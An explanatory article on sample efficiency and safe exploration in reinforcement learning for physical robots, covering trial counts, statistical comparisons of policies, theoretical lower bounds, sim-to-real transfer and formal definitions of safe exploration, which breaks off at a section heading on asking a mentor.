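# Sample efficiency and safe exploration in reinforcement learning for physical robots

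## How a robot learns by trial and error, and how trials are counted

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour by acting, observing the result and favouring the actions that lead to more reward. Nobody gives it the right answer in advance. Programs trained this way play board games and video games better than people do, and engineers have used the same methods to make robots walk, grasp and assemble parts. However, the methods need many attempts, often millions. Simulated attempts take only computing time, but a physical robot has to carry out each attempt with its own motors.

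Learning by trial and error raises two research problems. One is sample efficiency, or how little interaction with the world a method needs to reach a given performance. The other is safe exploration, which means trying unfamiliar actions while staying within safety limits during learning as well as afterwards.

### Putting a plug into a socket

Researchers often use a task in which a robot arm already holds a plug and must push it into a socket, because the task is simple to describe but easy to get wrong. One attempt from start to end is called a trial, or episode. Each decision the robot makes is a step, and the number of steps in a trial is the horizon, written H. *Event2Reward* (2026), a paper on robotic rewards, allows at most 190 steps per trial and counts a trial as a success when the plug sits fully in the socket.

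The state is the situation of the arm, plug and socket at a given moment. The robot observes it only through its sensors. For its version of the task, *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two wrist cameras and readings of the gripper's position, speed and contact forces. The action is six numbers that specify a small shift along each of three axes and a small turn about each. A person marks whether the plug went in, and the reward is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise. Learning does not have to cover everything the arm does. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a study of connector insertion, the top level of control sets a new target ten times a second, and a conventional controller running 500 times a second turns that target into forces.

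The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what the robot senses into an action. Learning means changing the policy to increase its discounted return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and γ is a number slightly below 1. If every success gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, a success 50 steps away adds about 0.6 to the return and one 190 steps away adds about 0.15, so quicker successes count for more.

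Since the reward arrives only at the end, most steps give the learner nothing to go on. The critic fills the gap. It is a second network, written Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted return that follows if the robot takes action a in state s and obeys its policy from then on. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, set out the standard way to train it. Each step leaves a record of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. From these the learner computes a target:

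y = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′)

Here a′ is an action the current policy picks in s′, and Q̄ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, so that the target does not shift with every update. The learner then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error ½(Q(s, a) − y)².

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plug rests on the rim of the socket and the critic's estimate for a slight tilt is 0.40. The arm tilts the plug, and the pins slip into the holes. This step earns no reward, so r = 0, but the copy of the critic gives the next action a value of 0.80. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, so the old estimate was 0.392 too low. If each update corrects a tenth of the error, the estimate rises from 0.40 to about 0.44. At the next step, the plug slides fully into the socket and the trial ends. The reward is 1 and there is no future value to add, so the target is 1 and the estimate for that action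 rises from 0.80 to 0.82.

A success thus corrects only the last estimate before it, and earlier estimates improve in later updates, one step further back each time, which is slow over 190 steps. One remedy is to add up several real rewards before using the critic's estimate. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays Atari video games by moving a real joystick, and they add up twelve rewards.

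The policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly, so if the critic overestimates an action, the policy will choose it more often. Liu and colleagues saw this on hardware, where faulty estimates kept sending the arm away from its target. A common precaution is to train two critics and use the lower of their two estimates, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *CIDER* with an arm that learned six tasks in succession.

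### Old data, new data and imagined data

On-policy methods learn only from data collected by the current policy, and discard that data once the policy changes. Off-policy methods store every step in a replay buffer and reuse it. The critic update above permits this because a′ comes from the current policy, no matter who or what chose a. The buffer can also hold experience from other sources. Li and colleagues mix the robot's own attempts with human demonstrations and an operator's corrections.

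Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review based largely on work at Google, estimate that on-policy methods need around ten times as many samples as off-policy methods in standard configurations, though tuning can reduce this to two or three times on some tasks. People still choose on-policy methods because they are easier to use and more stable, and the extra samples hardly matter in a fast simulator. Off-policy methods can also learn more from each step by raising the update-to-data ratio, the number of learning updates per step taken in the world, but As and colleagues warn that this can amplify the critic's errors.

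The methods described so far are model-free, meaning that the robot learns what to do without learning to predict what will happen. Model-based methods learn a predictor, or world model, and use it to plan or to practise. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) used one for practice in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. Their program played the real game for a while, trained a network to predict the next screen image and reward, improved its policy in the game simulated by that network, and then repeated the cycle. It made about 100,000 decisions in the real game and some 15 million in the simulated one.

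Learned models can also greatly reduce the interaction a robot needs. Ibarz and colleagues compare two similar experiments in stacking Lego blocks. The model-free experiment took a little over two hours of interaction, while the one that used learned models took about ten minutes. However, a policy can exploit a world model wherever its predictions are too optimistic, and small errors grow as each prediction feeds the next. To limit this buildup of error, Kaiser and colleagues restarted the simulated game from a real recorded state, typically every 50 steps.

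None of these methods can discover that an action is good if it never occurs in the data. Liu and colleagues report that when exploration stops, the arm's movements get smaller and smaller until it hovers around one spot, with the plug still outside the socket. So the learner must sometimes take an action other than the one that currently looks best. The crudest method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε. Javed and colleagues set ε to 1/64 and chose an action 15 times a second, so the learner made a random choice about once every four seconds. For continuous movements, researchers usually add noise to the action or give a small bonus reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. Theorists have proved lower bounds on the number of trials that exploration requires.

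### Frames, steps, trials and hours

An experiment can look several times larger or smaller depending on the unit in which a paper reports its data. Much of the confusion comes from the Atari games that were long the standard benchmark. The games show 60 frames, or screen images, per second. Most programs hold each action they choose for four frames, so the number of frames is four times the number of decisions.

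Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) argued in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* for counting frames, including skipped ones, rather than episodes. In many games a better player survives longer, so a fixed number of episodes gives faster learners more data. The customary budget was 200 million frames, but some programs used far more. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* that Agent57, the first program to surpass the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, needed nearly 80 billion frames.

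The time that any of these figures represents is the number of decisions multiplied by the frames each decision lasts, divided by the frame rate.

| Amount of experience | Rate | Time in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion frames | 60 per second | about 42 years |
| 200 million frames | 60 per second | about 39 days |
| 1 million steps | 10 per second | about 28 hours |
| 600,000 steps | 30 per second | about 5.6 hours |
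| 100,000 decisions of four frames | 60 frames per second | about 1.9 hours |

The row with 600,000 steps is the experiment by Javed and colleagues. Their agent took in 30 camera images a second and chose an action at every second image, while the game ran at 60 frames a second. The same afternoon of play can therefore be counted as 600,000 steps, 300,000 decisions or 1.2 million Atari frames.

A million steps is far fewer than 200 million frames, but an arm that makes ten decisions a second needs more than a day of uninterrupted motion to complete them. That is about 5,300 full-length trials of the plug task. If it takes ten seconds to pull the plug out and start again, resets add nearly fifteen hours. A simulator can save time by running copies in parallel. As and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in 8,192 simulated worlds at once, so a million steps means about 122 in each.

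Training times also need to be compared with care. *SERL* (2024), a software package for learning on real robots, reports 25 to 50 minutes of training per policy for tasks such as inserting a circuit board. Ibarz and colleagues report two to three hours for a few hundred trials of image-based tasks, including resets and network training. Liu and colleagues needed only eight minutes before their arm inserted the plug in 50 out of 50 trials, but the arm had a human demonstration to guide it, and they did not vary the starting conditions.

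*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) defines data efficiency as the smallest amount of data after which performance passes a chosen threshold. This measure is sensible, but a figure for sample efficiency is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and what the robot had been given beforehand.

### What changes on a physical robot

A physical robot cannot run faster than real time or pause the world while it computes. In an ordinary benchmark, the game is paused until the program has chosen its action, whereas a real plug keeps slipping in the gripper. Javed and colleagues measured a delay of about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames of an Atari game, between an image appearing on the screen and the joystick completing the response. This excludes the time a neural network would need to choose the action.

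This delay makes the robot clumsy and also violates RL's assumption of a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. With a delay, the action takes effect in a state that the robot has not yet seen. Ibarz and colleagues tested two leading off-policy algorithms on simulated walking and grasping, and both learned efficiently with no delay but failed once the delay grew. Giving the policy its recent observations and actions helps, because it can then learn to extrapolate.

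After each trial, someone or something must return the robot and its surroundings to a starting state. This step, called the reset, takes one command in a simulator but can be as hard as the task itself in a workshop. For example, when a robot is learning to screw a cap onto a bottle, the cap has to come off again before the next trial.

Data from a physical robot reflect that particular robot and its condition at the time, which changes as parts wear. Ibarz and colleagues found that damage to a grasping robot's fingers cut the success of an otherwise excellent policy by 5% within 800 grasps. Javed and colleagues wore out the plastic gears in their first motors, and then the joystick, which the robot moved more roughly than people do. After fixing both problems, they found that policies learned on one robot did worse on a second robot of identical design. In Pong, the paddle moved the right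 way but narrowly missed the ball.

Some mistakes cannot be undone by a reset. A robot cannot unweld two pieces of metal, and a fall may break a leg. Many RL algorithms assume that the learner can get from any state to any other. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption is false after a catastrophic action.

### Two meanings of safety

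The best-known statement of the safe exploration problem is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016). A learning agent must sometimes take actions that seem less than ideal given what it knows, in order to learn about its environment. These actions are dangerous because the agent doesn't understand their consequences well, and common exploration methods, such as ε-greedy, don't distinguish harmless actions from disastrous ones. More purposeful exploration can be even more dangerous, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that acts at random. Engineers can often program in an override, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works well when there are few possible disasters and the designers know them all.

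"Safe" can describe either the learning process or the policy it produces. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that some methods aim to prevent violations, meaning occasions on which the robot exceeds a safety limit, during training. Others break the limits during training but produce a final policy that respects them. The second kind may be enough if training happens in a simulator, but on hardware it may break many plugs. Even a robot that did no harm while learning can still behave unexpectedly when it meets something it has not seen before, as Ibarz and colleagues note. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting the violations of each limit separately, both during training and in operation.

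The usual formal framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward, and a rule for where trials start. A CMDP adds a safety constraint, most often in the form of a cost c(s, a) with a budget ξ. Wachi and colleagues write the most popular version as

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ ξ

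where V_r is the expected discounted reward of policy π over a trial and V_c its expected discounted cost. Part of the attraction is convenience. Cost adds up just as reward does, so a critic can estimate it in the same way, and an algorithm can fold the two together by subtracting some multiple of the cost from the reward.

An expected cost is an average, though, and averages can hide a good deal. Suppose the arm incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it presses harder than 20 newtons, with a budget of 0.5 per trial (ignoring the discount). A policy that is gentle in 99 trials and crushes the socket for 50 steps in the hundredth has an average cost of exactly 0.5. It satisfies the constraint. Anyone who wants to rule out that hundredth trial has to require instead that the cost stay under its limit at every single step, with probability 1:

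P[c(s_h, a_h) ≤ ξ] = 1 for every step h

where c can now be the force itself and ξ the 20 newtons. Between these lies a limit on the probability that a trial contains any violation at all. That probability can never exceed the expected number of violating steps, so an average budget of 0.01 would guarantee that at most one trial in a hundred goes wrong. A very small average budget does buy real protection, at the price of being stricter than necessary.

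*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) rates limits that must hold at every step as significantly harder to handle than limits that must hold only on average, because the policy must meet them whatever chance events occur. Engineers often enforce the every-step limits with a safety filter, separate from the learner, that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a violation.

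Both formulas constrain a single policy, but a robot goes through many policies as it learns, and the early ones are bad. An algorithm can eventually solve a CMDP after breaking its constraint on every earlier trial. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore requires the constraint to hold with probability 1 during training as well. This stricter requirement can increase the number of trials needed. Ibarz and colleagues, who kept a walking robot upright by limiting its roll and pitch, caution that bounds that are too tight restrict exploration and can slow learning. For example, an arm that may never press harder than 5 newtons cannot learn to seat a plug that needs 15.

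## What mathematics says about the number of trials

Even a robot with no safety limits would need many trials. Outcomes vary by chance, and the robot can encounter too many situations to try each one. A reward may require a long sequence of correct actions, and it may arrive long after the choices that earned it. Theorists have worked out how many trials each of these difficulties requires in simplified problems, and in some cases they have proved that no algorithm can succeed with fewer.

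### Telling two policies apart

Suppose an engineer changes a policy for inserting plugs and wants to know whether its success rate has risen from 90% to 95%. Each trial gives a single success or failure, and luck affects the count. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a standard formula for the number of trials that each policy needs:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

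Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does. Comparing rates of 0.90 and 0.95 requires about 435 trials of each policy, or 870 in all. At 30 seconds per trial, including the reset, the robot works for more than seven hours for one comparison. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, a guide to clinical trials, applies the same calculation to repeat surgery in 5% of patients against 10% and gets 433 patients per group. The small difference is due to rounding.

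The number is large because the error in a measured success rate shrinks slowly as trials are added. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. After 50 trials of each policy, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, as large as the improvement being measured. After 435 trials of each, it is 1.8 points, and a true gap of 5 points is usually detectable.

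Because the formula divides by the squared difference, small improvements take many more trials to detect than large ones. About 20 trials of each policy are enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 90% one. Telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials of each, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning.

Robot researchers seldom run that many trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that they usually run 10 to 60 per setting, because somebody has to reset the scene each time. Even if a policy never fails in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The arm that Liu and colleagues trained inserted its plug in all 50 trials, which puts the limit at 5.8%, so a policy that fails once in 18 trials on average could have produced the same result.

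An evaluator who keeps adding trials until the result looks significant will too often find a difference that is not there. Snyder and colleagues designed a test that corrects for this, so the evaluator can check the score after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of the same kind. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that 25% to 35% fewer trials were needed than in a fixed batch of 2,000 simulated trials. These reductions are useful, but the number of trials needed still grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected.

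A learning robot does not have to run such a test after every update, because its critic learns from each step as well as from the final result. But the critic still has to average over the same chance events.

### A lock with twenty steps

Learning can be slow even when nothing is random. The standard illustration is the combination lock, a problem with 20 steps and two possible actions at each. One action leads to the next step and the other to a dead end, from which the learner cannot recover during that trial. The only reward comes after 20 correct actions in a row.

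A learner that acts at random opens the lock with probability 1/2²⁰ per attempt, so it needs 1,048,576 attempts on average. At 30 seconds each, that is about a year of continuous operation. The ε-greedy method can take far longer. Before the first reward, the learner has no basis for its preferences, and they may be wrong at every step. If they are, and ε is 1/64, the value Javed and colleagues used, the learner takes each correct action with probability 1/128, and its chance of taking 20 in a row is about one in 10⁴².

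Now suppose the learner can recognise a dead end and remember how it got there. Each failure reveals the correct action at one step, because only one other action is left. On the next attempt, the learner repeats the steps it knows and guesses from there. It can fail at most 20 times, so it opens the lock by the 21st attempt, within ten and a half minutes.

This saving depends on recognizing a dead end on reaching it. If all wrong sequences looked alike until the end of the trial, each failure would rule out only one sequence in a million, and remembering failures would only halve the average number of trials.

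It also depends on the dead ends doing no damage. Twenty misaligned pushes against a socket may leave only scratches, but a walking robot that falls 20 times may be too damaged to make a 21st attempt. A robot that must not fail even once needs to know something about dead ends before it enters them, and such safety constraints also make learning harder.

Practical algorithms perform between random play and perfect memory. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) used a lock with four actions and some randomness, where uniformly random play again had about one chance in a million of opening a 20-step lock. A standard deep-learning method did best on this lock with random exploration turned almost off. Another approach gives the learner a bonus for reaching states it predicts badly, which are usually new. With this bonus, a widely used on-policy algorithm solved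 locks of 5 and 10 steps in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021).

### When the reward is both noisy and late

Most tasks combine chance with delay. A slight tilt of the plug may raise the probability of success by a few points, and the robot learns the outcome a hundred steps later. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved how many trials this can require. Their result is a minimax lower bound, meaning that for every algorithm there is some problem of the given size on which it needs at least this many trials on average:

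trials ≥ (1/3456) × (H³SA/ε²) × ln(1/δ)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the horizon, or number of steps in a trial. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total reward in a trial is at most H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

For a problem not much bigger than the lock, with H = 20, A = 2 and S = 66, the bound is about 23,000 trials if we allow a shortfall of 1% of the maximum reward (ε = 0.2) and a 5% chance of failure. At 30 seconds each, those trials would take about eight days. The lock took 21 trials. The extra trials are needed mainly to determine whether a high reward came from good choices or from chance.

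Halving ε quadruples the bound, as in the comparison of two policies. Greater certainty has a smaller effect, since reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% raises the bound by only about 77%. The cube of H overstates the effect of longer trials, because longer trials also offer more reward. If the permitted shortfall stays at 1% of the maximum reward, ε grows with H, and doubling H only doubles the bound.

The proof uses problems that resemble a large collection of coins, all fair except one. The learner decides how long to wait, moves down a branching tree to one of many end points, and chooses an action there. Every choice but one leads with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at each later step, or to a bad state, which gives none. The exception is a single action, at one end point and one time step, that is slightly more likely to lead to the good state.

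The learner has to test every combination of moment, end point and action, and the number of combinations is proportional to HSA. Because reaching the good state is worth a reward proportional to H, a loss of ε corresponds to a difference in probability of about ε/H. The number of trials needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to its square, so each combination takes about H²/ε² trials. Multiplying this by the number of combinations gives a total proportional to H³SA/ε².

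*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, attributes the third factor of H to requiring a guarantee that covers all H steps at once. The coin problems suggest a simpler reason, that the learner has to find the right moment. Domingues and colleagues show that the dependence on H falls to H² when the rules are the same at every step, and Dann and Brunskill had proved the bound for this case in 2015. The laws of physics do not change from step to step, so H² is usually the better guide for a robot.

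Earlier theorists mostly worked with discounted rewards, where 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2012 that the number of samples needed can grow as 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million when γ = 0.99.

An algorithm can reach this lower bound. Theorists often measure regret, the total reward a learner loses over K trials by not following the best policy from the start. The lower bound on regret is of order √(H³SAK), or an average loss of √(H³SA/K) per trial. That average falls to ε after about H³SA/ε² trials, the same quantity as before.

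In 2017 Azar, Osband and Munos came within logarithmic factors of the bound with their UCBVI algorithm. It counts how often the learner has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried ones, so the learner tries them more often. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, removed the remaining factors for large numbers of trials by making the bonus shrink faster as the count rises. For finite problems of this kind, no algorithm can improve the worst case by more than a constant factor.

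*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that theorists have recently settled the limits on sample efficiency for several major types of finite problem, though not all. Model-based algorithms can achieve optimal sample efficiency even when data are scarce. Standard versions of Q-learning, a model-free method, fall short in some cases. It is still unknown whether any model-free method can be optimal in every case while keeping its advantage in memory.

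### Too many states to visit

All these bounds grow with S, which is enormous for a robot. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven velocities, and dividing each of these 14 quantities into ten bins gives 10¹⁴ states. At ten steps a second, the arm would need more than 300,000 years to visit each state once. The bins would still be too coarse for a task like inserting a plug, since a joint that turns through 300 degrees would have bins 30 degrees wide. This count also leaves out the plug, the socket and the camera images.

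A robot therefore has to generalise from the states it has visited to those it has not. In the simplest version that theorists study, a list of d numbers, called features, describes each combination of state and action, and the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The learner then has to estimate only d weights instead of a separate value for each of 10¹⁴ states. In supervised learning, where the learner is given labelled examples, the number of examples needed for such a task grows only polynomially with d (as a fixed power of d).

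Learning by trial and error can take far more examples than supervised learning, because the learner has to find the informative ones itself. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example with A decisions, where one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 1/2. Even a learner that knows this pattern has to try a number of decisions proportional to A. In supervised learning, the number of examples needed usually depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Here there is one hypothesis for each decision that could be the best, so the logarithm is about 14 when A is a million.

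Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that long tasks can present the same difficulty even with good features. They assumed that a weighted sum of the features predicts the value of every policy with an error of order √(H/d), where the total reward in a trial is at most 1. The learner may still need a number of trials that grows exponentially with H, even if nothing is random and it knows exactly how the world responds to its actions but not what the reward is. The number of trials can also grow exponentially when the features describe the best policy perfectly.

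Du and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is that the learner does not know in which situations it needs to be accurate. Ordinary regression would work with data from a fixed set of situations, but the learner has to choose which situations to sample without knowing which ones a good policy will meet.

Their result on values left open whether perfect features would help. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) showed that a learner may still need at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) samples, where Ω hides constants, when the value of acting optimally is exactly a weighted sum of the features. This holds even with a simulator that can start from any state the learner requests.

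The construction relies on the fact that a space of d dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so measuring along one gives almost no information about the others. Weisz and colleagues give each state a large set of actions whose features point in such directions and make one of them the best. Near the end of a trial, the best action is better by only an exponentially small amount, and the randomness in the final reward hides this difference. But if that reward is not random either, the problem is fully deterministic, and Wen and Van Roy had shown in 2013 that a learner with perfect features then needs to act suboptimally in at most d trials.

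Even if real tasks have larger differences between actions, a robot learning in the world may still need exponentially many trials. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) constructs problems in which the best action is always better than the others by at least 1/24, yet the number of trials remains exponential. Du and colleagues had proved that a fixed gap like this makes learning efficient if the learner can start from any state it chooses, which is possible in simulators but mostly not on physical robots. In these problems, free choice of the starting state accounts for the whole difference between a polynomial and an exponential number of trials.

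### How structure helps robots escape the worst case

The lower bounds describe worst cases. Robots' tasks cannot all be that hard, because robots do learn, often within an hour. Du and colleagues argue that their examples are not pathological, because almost every choice of features admits a hard problem. But that problem need not resemble the tasks people give to robots, which usually have structure that makes them easier.

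Linear dynamics are the clearest case. Suppose that the arm's next 14 positions and velocities are a linear function of the current 14 and of seven motor commands. The system then has 14 × 21 = 294 unknown coefficients. Each step supplies 14 equations, so without noise 21 suitably varied steps determine all the coefficients, which takes about two seconds of motion. Du and colleagues list linear systems with quadratic costs among the problems solvable with a polynomial number of samples, along with problems in which many images correspond to a few underlying states. However, real arms are approximately linear only near one posture, and contact breaks even that approximation, because a plug that moves freely a millimetre above the socket may stop abruptly at the rim.

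A weaker assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Kernel models can express this because they predict from similar past cases. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound that grows as H⁴ for linear models and up to H⁶ for kernel models. With H = 20 steps, H³ is 8,000, H⁴ is 160,000 and H⁶ is 64 million. These figures leave out the bounds' other terms, so even a polynomial bound can exceed the number of trials a robot could carry out.

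Demonstrations remove much of the search. One recording of a person opening the combination lock contains all 20 correct actions. The lower bounds of Du and colleagues imply that, for some tasks, learning from an expert takes exponentially less data than learning by trial and error. Demonstrations also show which situations a good policy will meet, information that the learner in that work lacked.

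Starting some trials partway through the task has a similar effect. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on finding the shapes of molecules, analyses a learner that practises on a one-step lock, then a two-step lock, and so on. Even with random exploration, the amount of practice needed grows roughly as the cube of the lock's length, whereas it doubles with every added step if the learner explores the full lock randomly from the start. An engineer can do something comparable by first placing the plug just above the socket and later moving it further away.

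A simulator can provide this kind of help without a person. The usual practice is to train a policy in simulation and then run it on the robot. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues restate a classical guarantee for this practice in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024). If the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε_sim, the policy that performs best in simulation earns at most 2H²ε_sim less reward on the robot than the best real policy. With H = 20 and ε_sim = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.8 out of a possible 20, which may be good enough.

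Doing better than the simulator's accuracy allows can take an extremely large number of real trials. Wagenmaker and colleagues use a lock that is identical in simulation and reality until just before the end. The best policy takes the second action at nearly every step in the simulator but always takes the first in reality. The robot can discover this only by reaching the far end of the real lock. If it follows the simulated policy with some random actions mixed in, it needs on the order of 2^H trials. For ε-greedy learning without a simulator, they prove a lower bound of order 2^(H/2).

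Their solution is to use the simulator to learn how to explore. They train a set of policies that together reach every part of the simulated world, whether or not they earn reward. The robot runs one of these policies up to some step and then acts at random. This works on the lock because the route to the far end is the same in the simulator and the real world, even though the best policy differs.

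In other cases, the simulator's errors may cause the exploring policies to miss the states that matter, but Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the policies get close to them. The number of steps left to cover grows only logarithmically. Random search needs a number of trials that is exponential in the number of steps, so here it needs only polynomially many. This proves that a simulator can exponentially reduce real-world exploration even where its best policy fails.

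The theorem assumes that d features capture how both worlds respond to actions and that the simulator's error is at most λ/(64dHA³), where λ measures how easily policies can reach all parts of the simulated world. With ten features, 20 steps and two actions, the error must be below one part in 100,000 even if λ is 1. The number of real trials that the theorem guarantees will be enough grows as d²H¹⁶/ε⁸. Ignoring the other terms, H¹⁶ is smaller than 2^(H/2) only for trials longer than 256 steps. The theorem therefore describes how the number of trials grows but is of little use for predicting how many a particular robot will need.

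The idea worked on hardware with a much less accurate simulator. Wagenmaker and colleagues had a robot arm push a puck from the centre of a table to the edge. A policy trained to do this in simulation failed on the real arm, even though they had varied the simulated friction during training, a technique called domain randomisation. Further learning on the arm, starting from that policy and using data it gathered, failed in all six runs. When 15 exploration policies from the simulator gathered the data instead, all six runs succeeded. If the two methods were equally good, all six successes would fall to one method and all six failures to the other only twice in 924 times. Six runs of each method are enough to detect a difference that large, but detecting a difference of five percentage points would take hundreds of runs of each.

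## What mathematics says about exploring without harm

The learner that opens the combination lock within 21 attempts can start over after every dead end. Without restarts, even the best learner can fail permanently. Suppose a robot has to press one of two buttons and knows nothing about either. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, with no way back from either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Before pressing a button, the robot can't distinguish this world from one in which the buttons are swapped. Whatever rule it follows, in at least one of the two worlds it chooses wrongly with probability at least one half. Over T steps, its expected loss in that world is at least (T − 1)/2.

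A third button that does nothing would help only if the robot already knew the button did nothing. Without prior knowledge, a robot cannot certify any untried action as safe, so every guarantee of safe exploration rests on an assumption. Theorists may assume that the robot can recover from any mistake, that it starts with some knowledge of what is safe, or that it can ask someone who knows what is safe.

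### States with no way back

Ergodicity is the common assumption that a learner can get from any state to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that most physical systems would break before they had explored very much. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to its starting state.

They base their definition of safety on the ability to return. Suppose that somebody recalls the robot at a random time T. An exploring policy is safe at level q if there is a return policy π_r such that

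E[P(the robot gets from s_T back to s₀ by following π_r)] ≥ q

where s₀ is the home state and s_T is wherever the robot happens to be when the recall comes. E averages over chance events and over the robot's uncertainty about how its world works.

Moldovan and Abbeel use small examples to show that simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of forbidden states and actions is not enough, because a safe policy and an unsafe one may take the same action in the same state but differ in how often they visit that state. Requiring that a way home exist in every world the robot considers possible is not enough either. If the way home is to the left in one world and to the right in another, the robot may turn the wrong way.

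Planning in an average of the possible worlds can also make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose a rover is about to enter a ditch whose soil is equally likely to be firm or loose. The rover can always climb out if the soil is firm and never can if it is loose, so its true chance of getting out is 50%. In the averaged world, however, each attempt succeeds with probability one half regardless of earlier failures, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to escape eventually.

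Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a lower bound on safety by planning in the averaged world and subtracting at each step a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the possible worlds. In the ditch the penalty is 0.5 per attempt, so the estimated chance of escape v satisfies v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v, which gives v = 0. The planner never overestimates safety, but it treats a ditch with a 50% chance of escape as inescapable and may rule out exploration that the robot's owner would have accepted. On simulated maps, including Martian terrain, the method still explored better than methods with no safety constraint, because a rover that gets stuck early learns nothing more.

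### Trying everything

One could drop the requirement to return and ask only that the robot eventually behave well. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this leads to disaster if the robot must do so in a broad enough range of worlds. The proof concerns asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected future reward in any world that a computer could simulate eventually approaches the best still obtainable from their current situation.

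Suppose the agent has tried a manoeuvre a hundred times without benefit and never tries it again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world the 101st attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent would not be optimal there, so it cannot stop after a hundred attempts or any other number. The strongest form of the result is that the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

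Some of those plans are dangerous. If one of them destroys the agent with probability ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that limit is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.7% after 5,000. In the long run, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. For example, a rover stuck on level ground can no longer drive off a cliff. The proof assumes that the real world does not provide near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring.

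Few engineers would require a robot to perform well in every computable world, and without that requirement a robot can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. At the start, testing the uncertain action once raises the expected discounted value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed test at step 100, the probability that the action will ever give a reward is below 1%, and one more test would lower the value to 0.455 or less. A learner that maximises expected reward then stops testing the uncertain action. It may miss a large reward, but it also stops taking risks that are unlikely to bring one.

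### Asking a mentor

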